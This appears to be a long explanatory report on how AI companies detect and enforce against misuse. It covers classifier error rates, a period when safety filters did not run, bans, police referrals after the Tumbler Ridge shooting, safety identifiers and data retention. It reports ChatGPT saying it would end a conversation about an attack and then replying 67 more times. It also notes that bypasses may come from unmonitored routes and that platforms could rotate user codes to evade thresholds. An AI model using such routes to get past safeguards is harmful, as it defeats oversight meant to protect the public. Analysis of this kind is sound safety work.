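The two rates in this example come from Alfano and colleagues and apply to different units. The 93.1% is a share of harmful chunks, while the 5% is the limit they set for harmless sessions. Repeating the calculation with their session results, 94.1% and 5.44%, avoids this mismatch and gives an even lower answer.

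| Check | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with 93.1% and 5% | 931 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Probe's session rates | 941 | About 54,350 | 1.7% |
| Probe's session rates at a stricter threshold | 802 | About 9,790 | 7.6% |
| Illustration after a second check | 838 | About 500 | 63% |

The stricter threshold catches fewer harmful sessions and still leaves more than nine in ten flags wrong. The last row assumes a second check that keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, which is demanding because the first check has already misclassified those harmless sessions. If both checks misclassify security testing as an attack, the second will remove far fewer false flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine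 different types of check.

A flag can justify blocking a request but not banning the user. An honest user whose request is blocked by mistake loses an answer and can usually try again, but one who is banned may lose their account and everything in it. If each session belonged to a different person, banning everyone flagged by the first check would remove 49,950 honest users to catch 931 dishonest ones. Even after the second check, about 500 of the 1,338 bans would be wrong.

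Interrupting one harmless session in 20 would make most services very annoying, so a company would normally use a check with that error rate to choose sessions for closer review rather than to block them. The company can block on weaker evidence where the possible harm is extreme, as with biological weapons.

Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than one flag, but only if the mistakes are unrelated. A security tester who does the same legitimate job every day may trigger the same false flag every day, so ten flags on that account could all come from one misunderstanding.

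### When the classifiers did not run

A classifier's detection rate covers only the traffic that reaches it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

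The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging, so the system sent nothing to reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent through the platforms. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

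This is fairly reassuring about what happened, though the search could have missed things just as a live classifier can. It is less reassuring about Anthropic's ability to notice a gap, because the company published a risk report in February 2026 without considering these platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

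The AI commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak that defeats them. Testers who attack only the public chatbot would never find such a route.

A company can look for these gaps by sending a harmless test request, which the classifier is set to block, through every route to the model. It can also count flags separately for each route. Even at the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's newer system, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags, so a count of zero over eleven months would have been hard to miss.

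## Deciding when to warn, suspend, ban or call the police

Once a classifier flags a conversation, the company must decide whether to act against the account as well as the request. If the user's account is with the model provider itself, the provider can look at earlier conversations first, and it can choose something milder than a ban. In a few cases it must also decide whether to tell the police.

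### From a flag to a penalty

OpenAI has described this process in the most detail, mainly in connection with violence. It says that after an automated system flags an account or conversation, trained staff assess it alongside the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. A limited number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria.

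Context can change the meaning of a message. A question about how quickly police reach a shopping centre might come from a crime writer, a nervous shopper or somebody planning an attack, and the rest of the conversation often shows which one.

People probably don't review every flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that staff "may review flagged content", and reviewing all of it would probably be hard for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Companies also close many accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Some of those bans required no reading of conversations, because Anthropic also bans accounts created from places it doesn't serve.

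| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | May warn about violations and their consequences | Warns users if it believes their prompts break the policy | Notifies users once it confirms a violation |
| Milder penalties | Limited access, blocked sharing of specific content | Stricter filters for a time, slower access | Restrictions on AI features |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the account and the user's other accounts | Loss of the account | Restrictions on the whole Google account |
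| Stated grounds | Severity, earlier violations, legal requirements | Repeated violations, unsupported location, breach of terms | Repeated violations |

Anthropic's stricter filters leave an account open while making it harder to misuse, but they will also block more of that user's harmless requests. Slowing an account down works against spam or distillation, which require many requests, but does little to stop a person who needs one dangerous answer.

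Anthropic can also "block or modify model outputs" when a user's input breaks the policy. ConductAtlas's *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commentary on the company's terms, objects that Anthropic could change an answer without telling the user. Users made a similar complaint in June, when Anthropic agreed to stop silently rerouting some requests.

Google's heaviest penalty, loss of the whole Google account, could harm a user the most. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account loses a chatbot and their history with it, but a Google account may also hold their email, photographs and documents, and other services may use that email address to reset passwords. Google does not say when it would go beyond restricting a user's access to its AI features.

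Restricting a user's access to other Google services as well as Gemini makes sense if a fraudster writes phishing messages with Gemini and sends them from Gmail, because the fraudster could still send them if Google restricted only Gemini. Such a broad restriction is much harder to justify for someone who keeps pasting jailbreaks into the chatbot. The threat may deter that person, but a mistaken restriction would do far more damage than the jailbreaks. Google could limit the penalty to its AI features unless it finds that the user also misused another service.

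Consumers whom Anthropic bans for breaking its usage policy lose access to the model, but they can still log in to delete their account or export their data. Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

### Severity, warnings and reasons

A company can ban someone for one act or wait for a pattern. One act is enough when the possible harm is severe and the evidence is clear, as with a clear attempt to build a bomb. OpenAI says it has "zero tolerance" for people who use its tools to help commit violence, and aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that merits a ban. For minor violations, a pattern is better evidence because it rules out a single odd message or a moment of curiosity, but the user can keep trying while the company waits.

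A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken ban. A warning also shows honest users what the rules forbid, and makes it harder for anyone who continues to claim they didn't know. But it alerts professional scammers that the company is watching, and gives them time to save their material and open new accounts. None of the three companies' enforcement pages includes figures on how many people stop after a warning, so the case for warning first rests mostly on how little harm a mistaken warning does.

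A temporary suspension is useful when the evidence is serious but incomplete. It stops further harm while staff investigate, and they can restore the account with little loss if they find nothing. A suspension with no end date is a ban in practice, so the company should tell the user when it will decide.

Companies also differ in how much they explain. Google promises a notification after a confirmed violation. OpenAI says it "may" notify a user with details and reasons. An explanation helps honest users change their behaviour or contest a mistake, but a detailed one can show an attacker which signal exposed them. A company can usually avoid this by naming the rule and the date of the conversation but not the detection method. It has a stronger reason to say nothing if an explanation could endanger a victim or warn a suspect about a police investigation.

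If a user pastes in a jailbreak once to get a rude joke, the company only needs to block the request, perhaps with an automatic notice that names the rule. No employee needs to read the user's other chats. If someone uses the same jailbreak to ask how to make a nerve agent, the company should have an employee review it immediately, because the request itself is dangerous.

After several blocked attempts on different days, a warning is reasonable. If the user continues, stricter filters or slower access would limit the risk without closing the account. Before suspending anyone, a reviewer should read enough to tell whether the flags came from separate attempts to defeat the safeguards or from one legitimate task that keeps triggering the same filter.

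For a confirmed scam, the company should ban the account and any others that clearly belong to the same person, without warning. A spreadsheet of victims and the amounts they have paid would be enough to confirm a scam, as would a match between the user's payment link and complaints to a bank, but a suspicious letter alone would not. The company should keep the evidence and tell the messaging or payment service involved, since the scammer can continue without the chatbot.

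### The privacy cost

To enforce rules this way, a company has to scan conversations that users may think of as private. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality requirements. Those measures reduce the risk that an employee will browse or leak chats, but a stranger may still read one.

The companies say less about how long they keep flagged chats. OpenAI's April description of its review process gives no period, though AWS sets a 30-day limit for some of the traffic it stores. Outside requests can also extend the time. Anthropic says, for example, that US agencies can ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a legal order to obtain it.

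The strongest reason not to scan chats routinely is that nearly everyone whose chats are scanned has done nothing wrong. Planned attacks are so rare that even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent people, and reviewers would then read their chats. Many of those chats would be about violent thoughts, abuse or mental illness, because those subjects set off such a classifier. People who know this may avoid asking for help. A company can also use a system built to find planned attacks to search for other subjects, because it changes its own rules or a government demands it.

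Scanning can reveal serious misuse that would otherwise stay hidden until someone got hurt. Scam victims can complain, but a user may be planning a shooting that nobody outside the conversation knows about. An automated scan also intrudes less than human reading if the company discards the result when the scan finds nothing. A company could scan for a short list of grave harms, show reviewers only the relevant part of a conversation at first, and hide the user's name until a reviewer finds something serious. Reviewers would need a way to request earlier messages, because without that context they would sometimes fail to recognise fiction.

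Government agencies can also request data. Content requests cover what a user wrote or the model answered, and non-content requests cover details such as a name or email address. Emergency requests are for cases where someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

| Requests received | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
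| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data for both content requests and seven of the other requests. Anthropic tells affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. The numbers are still small compared with the number of users, but OpenAI's total more than doubled in six months.

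### When a company contacts the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It doesn't publish definitions of those words, but in ordinary use a risk is imminent if the harm could happen soon, and credible if the person seems to mean it and could do it. OpenAI doesn't require a user to state the target, the means and the time before it notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

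A scam would not normally meet this test, although OpenAI has shared information about scam networks with the authorities. Most cases that lead to a ban for violence don't meet it either, and OpenAI says these stay between the company and the user.

Sometimes it is better to contact a family member than the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivated a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. An alert may bring help without a police visit, but it could make things worse for a teenager whose parent is violent.

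US law leaves companies less choice about child sexual abuse material. An online service that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that makes reports to its CyberTipline available to police. Companies don't have to search for the material, but OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline between January and June 2026. In November, the company released a new tool to detect such material, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

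Those six months of reports average more than 63,000 a quarter, while OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals about violence in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the gap is probably because a reviewer can decide whether an image shows abuse by looking at it, but has to predict what someone will do before referring them for planned violence.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

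OpenAI had banned the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that the company confirmed its staff had considered a police referral at the time. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that they had decided against one because the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

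O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave a slightly different explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had examined it, but they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". A person can be an imminent danger without discussing a plan, so a test that requires signs of planning is harder to meet than one that requires signs of risk.

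O'Leary said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems, and better detection of people who return after a ban. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that the company had already banned under the old criteria. When a company lowers its threshold for calling the police, it could review the most serious cases it recently declined to refer. There should be few enough for staff to check by hand.

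Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote in a letter that DW quoted.

### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI has not fully accepted the families' version of what happened inside the company. A page by the law firm Edelson, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the user's account, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided not to. The page is advocacy, but OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral and did not make one.

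British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. That is impossible to know, because the police would still have had to find the shooter, take the report seriously and have legal grounds to act.

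Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims that month. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new cases on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) put the number of lawsuits at 41 by 8 December.

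OpenAI tried to keep the chat logs secret, but on 3 December a federal judge rejected most of its arguments. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, chatbot conversations may have weaker protection than email.

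The chats became public on 8 December in a complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant. McIntyre reports that they begin in December 2024 with requests for stories about torturing fictional characters. In May 2025, according to the complaint, the user discussed a hypothetical attack on a shopping mall in Edmonton. ChatGPT refused and wrote that it was ending the conversation, but after she persisted, it wrote 67 more replies in the same thread. Days later she described a plan to attack a building in Calgary with explosives and a rifle, and ChatGPT again refused at first.

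These excerpts make OpenAI's explanation harder to accept. If the reviewers saw the May conversations, they knew of possible targets and, in one case, a means of attack. They may still have doubted that she was serious or close to acting, and she attacked neither place. Stacey's lawyers also chose the excerpts from a much larger record. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the model declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged her to seek professional help in over 500 messages. The excerpts and OpenAI's statement may both be accurate, but so many refusals also suggest that she needed closer attention than further refusals could provide.

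Stacey alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to contact the RCMP, partly from concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says Altman was not involved. No court has ruled on whether the company is liable. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province answered that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States. The judge is due to hear OpenAI's latest motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

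The outcome could affect how companies review accounts. If a company is liable for failing to report a warning that its staff read, it may refer many more doubtful cases to be safe. It might also have its staff read less, so that it could say it never knew. A duty that covered reasonable efforts to detect serious threats, as well as what a company did after finding one, would weaken the incentive not to look.

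### Missed warnings and needless police contact

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement, or about two a day. It announced the figure on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say which agencies received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges. The total can't show whether OpenAI is finding more genuine threats, making more mistaken referrals, or both.

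OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

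The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for something he would never have done, and we can't tell which from a news report. The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies is reasonable either way. A user might write a threatening message in answer to a question from ChatGPT, or as part of a story it had helped to write. Police can't tell if they see only one side of the conversation, so a company that makes a referral should send enough of both sides for them to judge the message.

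Police contact can be dangerous even if it doesn't lead to an arrest. Officers who expect an armed attacker may arrive ready to use force, and the person at the door may be a novelist or someone in a mental health crisis. But a missed warning can lead to more deaths than a mistaken referral, as it may have done in Tumbler Ridge, so contacting the police before anyone is certain is justified. The company can state its uncertainty in the referral so that officers can choose to phone or to visit with a mental health worker.

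OpenAI has also announced steps short of a police referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. These steps could interrupt someone early, but ending a chat may also cut off a distressed person whom ChatGPT was urging to get help. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to including the number of bans or of chats ended automatically. To judge the police referrals, outsiders would also need to know how many the police considered credible, and how many serious threats came to light only after OpenAI's reviewers had dismissed them.

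## Dividing enforcement between the platform and the model provider

OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker because she had a ChatGPT account. If she had used a chatbot built on OpenAI's model in another company's app, the two companies would have had to share the work of enforcement. OpenAI might have flagged the same conversations but needed the app's owner, who might not have read them, to identify her.

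### What each company knows

A platform usually knows more about its users than the model provider does. A retailer with a shopping assistant may hold a shopper's email address, payment card, delivery address and purchase history. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make people register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that platforms store an ID with every request they send, so they can later find a conversation that broke the rules.

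The platform also knows what its product is for, so it can limit what users can ask. OpenAI suggests menus in place of open text boxes, and existing help articles in place of newly written answers. A shopper who can only choose between "Where is my order?" and "How do I return this?" can't get the model to write a phishing message, but the retailer loses most of the benefit of using a language model.

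The model provider knows less about each person than the platform does, but it sees traffic from many apps. If the same odd prompt arrives through ten apps, each platform sees one request and only the provider sees the pattern. The provider still can't tell whether ten people sent the prompt or one person with ten accounts.

| | Platform | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email address, payment card, account history | A code, if the platform sends one |
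| Conversations | Those in its own app, if it keeps them | Those from many apps, if it may keep them |
| Action against one user | Warn, limit or close the account | Block requests, or block the user's code |
| Action against the whole app | Change or withdraw the feature | Suspend the platform's access |

Many platforms have no one assigned to review misuse. Anthropic tells them to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules, but it lists an internal human review system only among its most demanding suggestions. A platform may also hesitate to remove paying customers, but the threat of losing access to the model gives it a reason to act.

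### Making and sending a safety identifier

Suppose a shopper registers with the retailer and becomes customer 48213. To make a safety identifier for that shopper, the retailer puts the number through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of characters. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the input. The retailer then attaches the result to every request this shopper makes:

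identifier = H(secret key, customer number)

Here H is the hash function, and only the retailer knows the secret key. OpenAI asks only for a hash of a username, email address or internal ID, and doesn't mention a key. But a plain hash of an email address is weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A provider could also recognise the same address in two different apps. A secret key prevents both, which protects the shopper's privacy but makes it harder to notice one person misusing several apps.

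The identifier has to stay the same for as long as the person uses the service. If the retailer hashes email addresses, a shopper who changes their email address gets a new identifier and a clean record, so a permanent customer number works better. OpenAI suggests a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, but a block on a session ID is easy to escape because a new visit normally starts a new session.

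According to OpenAI, the safety identifier replaces an earlier field called "user" and is recommended but not compulsory. Developers have to add it separately to text, image and live speech requests because it does not carry over between them. A retailer that adds a voice assistant and forgets this step will send all its voice requests without the identifier.

### OpenAI's warnings and blocks

OpenAI describes two enforcement processes in detail, one for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity. Its guide to safety checks covers the first, in which OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the customer's whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. The guide's code samples use the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, so the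 process probably applies to later models too.

With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user instead. It may first delay that user's answers while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke the rules, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an "identifier blocked" error. The platform can have warnings and deactivation notices about individual identifiers sent to its support or investigations staff.

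OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a more lenient process for cybersecurity. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models. The whole organisation may lose access if the platform sends no identifiers, but if it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
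|---|---|---|
| Platform sends no identifiers | Warning email, then loss of GPT-5 for the organisation, usually after seven days | Temporary loss of access for the organisation |
| Platform sends identifiers | Block on one identifier | Temporary loss of access for one user, after human review and warnings |
| How the restriction ends | OpenAI "cannot currently unblock" an identifier | After seven days, or sooner if support staff agree |

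In the biology process, a platform normally has seven days to fix the problem before it loses access, while in the cybersecurity process, the loss of access itself lasts seven days.

Neither process covers fraud. If one of the retailer's shoppers asks for a fake bank notice, an identifier may help OpenAI tell the retailer which user to look at, but OpenAI has not promised to limit enforcement to that user. Most platforms expect fraud more than bioweapons, so identifiers help them less than the published process suggests.

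### Anthropic's field and requests that pass through an intermediary

Anthropic has an equivalent field, metadata.user_id. Sending user IDs is optional, and Anthropic asks platforms to hash them. It says the IDs allow it to "more precisely pinpoint violations", but does not say it will limit penalties to the user it identifies. Since Anthropic counts violations across a customer's whole account, a platform that sends IDs has less assurance than under OpenAI's biology checks that only the offending user will be penalized.

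When requests pass through an intermediary, the identifier has to pass through too. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that sends developers' requests to models from many providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the developer sets one identifier and the gateway puts it in whichever field the provider uses. If one provider is unavailable, the gateway sends the request and its identifier to another, so OpenAI and Anthropic could hold the same identifier for the same person.

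Small technical differences can undermine this. OpenAI accepts identifiers of up to 128 characters for image requests, while Vercel allows 64 and in one request format cuts off the rest. If a retailer sends image requests directly to OpenAI and text requests through Vercel, an identifier longer than 64 characters could make one shopper look like two. Two apps behind the same intermediary might also both use a short identifier such as "user_1", so blocking one user could block an unrelated one. Vercel recommends a random ID or a hash, which makes such duplicates extremely unlikely.

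Vercel also forwards identifiers when Azure or Amazon Bedrock runs the OpenAI model. In those cases Vercel puts the code in OpenAI's field, but OpenAI may not receive it, because Microsoft and AWS do the monitoring on those services.

### An app with 100,000 users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app has 100,000 users and 50 of them each send four requests a day that OpenAI's biology checks rate as high-risk. If the app doesn't send user identifiers, OpenAI sees 200 high-risk requests a day from one customer and warns that customer.

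The platform now has about a week to find the 50 abusive users. If it has stored a user ID with each request, it can run a filter over its records. A filter that catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags one honest user in 200 would leave about 545 accounts to check, or 78 a day. A large company could manage that, but a start-up with two employees might not. If the platform doesn't find them in time, OpenAI cuts it off, and 1,999 honest users lose the feature for each abusive one.

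With identifiers, the 200 requests fall under 50 codes that OpenAI can block one by one. In practice, OpenAI would make mistakes. If it caught 45 of the 50 and wrongly blocked one honest user in 10,000, about ten honest people would still lose access, far fewer than the 99,950 who would lose it without identifiers.

| Situation | Abusive users with access | Honest users without access |
|---|---|---|
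| Before any enforcement | 50 | 0 |
| No identifiers, whole app cut off | 0 | 99,950 |
| Identifiers, perfect blocking | 0 | 0 |
| Identifiers, with mistakes | 5 | 10 |
| Perfect blocking, then 20 return | 20 | 0 |

The last row covers the case where 20 of the 50 users open new accounts. The platform gives each of them a new code, which OpenAI cannot connect to the old one. If OpenAI takes five days to block a code and the users come back immediately each time, together they go on sending 80 dangerous requests a day. In a month they would use 120 codes and send 2,400 requests, with no more than 20 from any one code.

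Only the platform is likely to notice that a new account has the same payment card as a banned one. OpenAI tells platforms to have controls that stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. Checking identifiers such as payment cards therefore reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. If the app in the example used payment details to stop 15 of the 20 at sign-up, the remaining five would send 20 dangerous requests a day, a tenth of the original number.

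### Blocks that are hard to undo or explain

The platform can't easily help the ten honest users, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. The platform creates the identifiers, so it could issue each user a new one. But to OpenAI, this would look the same as a banned user returning, and OpenAI might hold it against the platform. A platform that is sure a block was a mistake should tell OpenAI before issuing a new identifier. It could also reasonably send a wrongly blocked user's requests to another company's model, though doing so would be reckless if the block was correct.

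The blocked person may not know that OpenAI is involved, because their contract is with the platform and they see only an error in its app. The platform's support staff may know that OpenAI blocked the code but not which message caused the block. A platform can at least warn users in its terms that the model provider may block them, and tell them whom to contact if that happens.

One code can also represent several people. A family may share an account, and a platform that sells to businesses might send one code per company. Blocking that code would cut off a whole office because of one employee's violation, a smaller version of the problem identifiers are supposed to solve.

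The system also depends on the platform's honesty. The studio behind the dating apps in Anthropic's September report was a platform that ran the scam itself. A dishonest platform could attach a new code to every request so that no code reached a threshold. The provider could look for customers whose codes almost never repeat, since people normally come back to an app they like. But that check would also flag honest apps that let people try the product without logging in.

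### When the provider keeps no conversations

The provider's staff can properly investigate a flagged conversation only if they can read it. By default, OpenAI keeps the prompts and responses that pass through its API in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. Approved business customers can use zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and responses, even in those logs. These customers are then responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

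When a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI can still check each request as it arrives. For these customers, it adds cybersecurity blocks on individual requests, which can stop an answer partway through. It can also restrict an identifier or a whole organisation once enough flags build up. But its staff can't read the flagged messages later to tell a security tester's repeated false alarms from an attack.

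Checks on single requests also miss misuse spread over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest administrator.

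Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. It expected customers to dislike the rule and thought it might lose business, but called the requirement "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI presented an alternative, called Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Conversations stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that only the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across related conversations. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the text. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

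This works well if the customer is honest. A hospital or bank has good reason to find out which of its users is planning an attack, and it can do so without sharing its records. If the customer is the offender, it receives a detailed warning that OpenAI has noticed something, while OpenAI's staff get only a category and a severity level.

In such cases, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing. It may then keep encrypted logs that staff can't read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may store flagged conversations and have staff read them. It also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's arrangement.

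Anthropic has softened its position too. AWS says that customers who qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, but the plan is for them to control the encryption keys and supply their own storage. The two companies started far apart, and both are now moving towards retention that the customer controls.

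None of this guarantees consumers privacy. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. A consumer who uses another company's app may benefit from that company's arrangement with OpenAI, but that company can still keep every conversation itself.

### How three cloud services monitor abuse

When a platform rents a model from a cloud company, the cloud company may take over the monitoring that the model's maker would otherwise do. Microsoft does this for the OpenAI models on Azure. Its systems look for signs of repeated abuse and then select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses. Microsoft says AI models review the sample by default and that authorised employees review it where necessary. For services in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. OpenAI does not get access to the prompts or responses.

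Customers with very sensitive data can apply for modified monitoring, under which Microsoft does not store their conversations for review or have staff read them, though automated checks may continue. If these checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

| | Azure, OpenAI's models | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud, other companies' "Advanced AI" models |
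|---|---|---|---|
| What the cloud company keeps | Conversations it selects for human review | Flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models, all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and responses |
| For how long | Not stated in its privacy guide | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who may read it | Microsoft staff | AWS staff, for flagged Fable traffic | Not stated in its logging rule |
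| What the model's maker receives | No prompts or responses | No stored prompts or responses | Not stated in its logging rule |

In an older version of its rules for Bedrock, AWS said it might share anonymised results from its classifiers with the models' makers. Anthropic could have learned from these results that its models were attracting more requests for malware, for example, but not who sent them. The current version doesn't mention sharing such results. The older version also ruled out any human review, which the current one allows for flagged Fable traffic.

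Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the models from other companies that it classes as "Advanced AI". It says it does this only to monitor for abuse, which doesn't by itself rule out sharing information with the model's maker. For its own less sensitive models, Google Cloud exempts customers with a Master Agreement from prompt logging by default, and others can apply for an exemption. On the separate Gemini API, Google keeps developers' prompts and outputs for 55 days.

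The rules can also vary within one cloud. For Claude on Azure, Microsoft provides the connection but says Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs. Microsoft may also share billing and usage information with Anthropic. Switching from an OpenAI model to Claude on the same Azure account may change which company handles a platform's user conversations. The platform should check this before telling users who can read their conversations.

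These arrangements protect customers' data from the model's maker, but they split the evidence of misuse among companies. If the user in Houze's example asked the first question through an app on Azure and the second through an app on Bedrock, Microsoft and AWS would each see one ordinary question, and OpenAI would see neither. The model provider's main advantage in enforcement is that it can compare many apps, and it loses much of that advantage when cloud companies do the monitoring.

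Microsoft has also described a tool that reports potentially abusive users to the platform, which decides what to do about them. Microsoft says the tool is separate from its abuse monitoring. The platform has to send a code for each user in the "user" field. When Microsoft announced the tool, the breakdown by individual user was still "coming soon". A report like this suits fraud better than an automatic block because the platform can compare it with payments and complaints before acting.

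### Cutting off a platform

Platforms are responsible for what their users do with a model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require API customers to ensure that their users follow the technical documentation, but few shoppers will know that this documentation exists.

A platform can struggle to meet those duties without damaging its product. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had received a warning considered blocking everything OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. The developer had seen the tool flag harmless input and thought that blocking everything it flagged "would kill my apps". One complaint doesn't show how often the tool is wrong, but a platform that fears losing access to its model has a reason to filter much more strictly than the provider's rules require.

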